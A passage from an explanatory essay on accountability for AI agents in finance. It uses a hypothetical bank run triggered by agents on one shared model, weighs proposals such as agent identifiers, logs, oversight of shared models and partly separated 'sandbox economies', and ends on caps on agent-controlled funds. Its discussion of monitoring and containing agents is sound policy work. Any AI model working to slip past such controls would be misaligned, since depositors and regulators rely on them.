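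Identifiers would be more useful if they named the model and its version, and if banks could read them immediately. After the first 300 withdrawals, the bank in the example could see that every request came from agents on the same model, and that depositors using other models were not withdrawing. It could then suspect a misreading, correct the story publicly and alert the developer while it still had more than £8 billion to pay out. The identifiers would have to be hard to fake, and developers' customers may not want to reveal which model they use.

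The proposals differ in which accountability gap they could close:

| Proposal | Tracing gap | Fault gap |
|---|---|---|
| Permits that narrow down the chain | Helps to show who exceeded a limit | No help if everyone stayed within the limits |
| Liability firebreaks | Let a client claim without tracing the mistake | Partly closed for clients, but not for outsiders |
| Agent identity and logs | Largely closed, if every firm keeps compatible records | Still open |
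| Oversight of shared models | Helps to show which firms relied on a model | Partly closed, because an overseer has a duty to act |

Oversight narrows the fault gap most because it makes someone responsible for the combined risk. The British law could give regulators that responsibility for suppliers that the Treasury designates. A regulator that failed in its duty would have to explain and correct the failure, but would probably not have to pay for it.

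### Separate markets for agents

The most ambitious proposal is to partly separate agents' dealings from the human economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues call markets where agents trade with each other "sandbox economies". They classify these by whether people designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how easily money and trouble can pass between them and the human economy. They think the world is drifting towards an unplanned agent economy with almost no barrier, and would prefer one that people design.

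Complete separation is possible for some tasks. Agents could bid for computing time with credits that have no value elsewhere, so a crash in the price of those credits would bankrupt nobody. But a treasury agent can't be completely separated, because its job is to move real deposits. Partial separation would limit exposure. If each of the 4,000 firms let agents control only 10% of its £5 million, the largest possible withdrawal by agents would be £2 billion, which the bank could easily pay. This limit would protect the bank whether the agents share a flaw or react to each other, so nobody would need to predict which will happen.

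The drawback is that people or simpler software must manage the other 90%, so firms lose much of the benefit they wanted from agents. Each firm would also gain by raising its agents' share a little, but the bank is safe only while the average share stays at or below 50%. A regulator would therefore have to enforce a limit, and at present it might have no authority over the firms. Even with a limit, human treasurers who noticed agents withdrawing their 10% could decide to move the rest.
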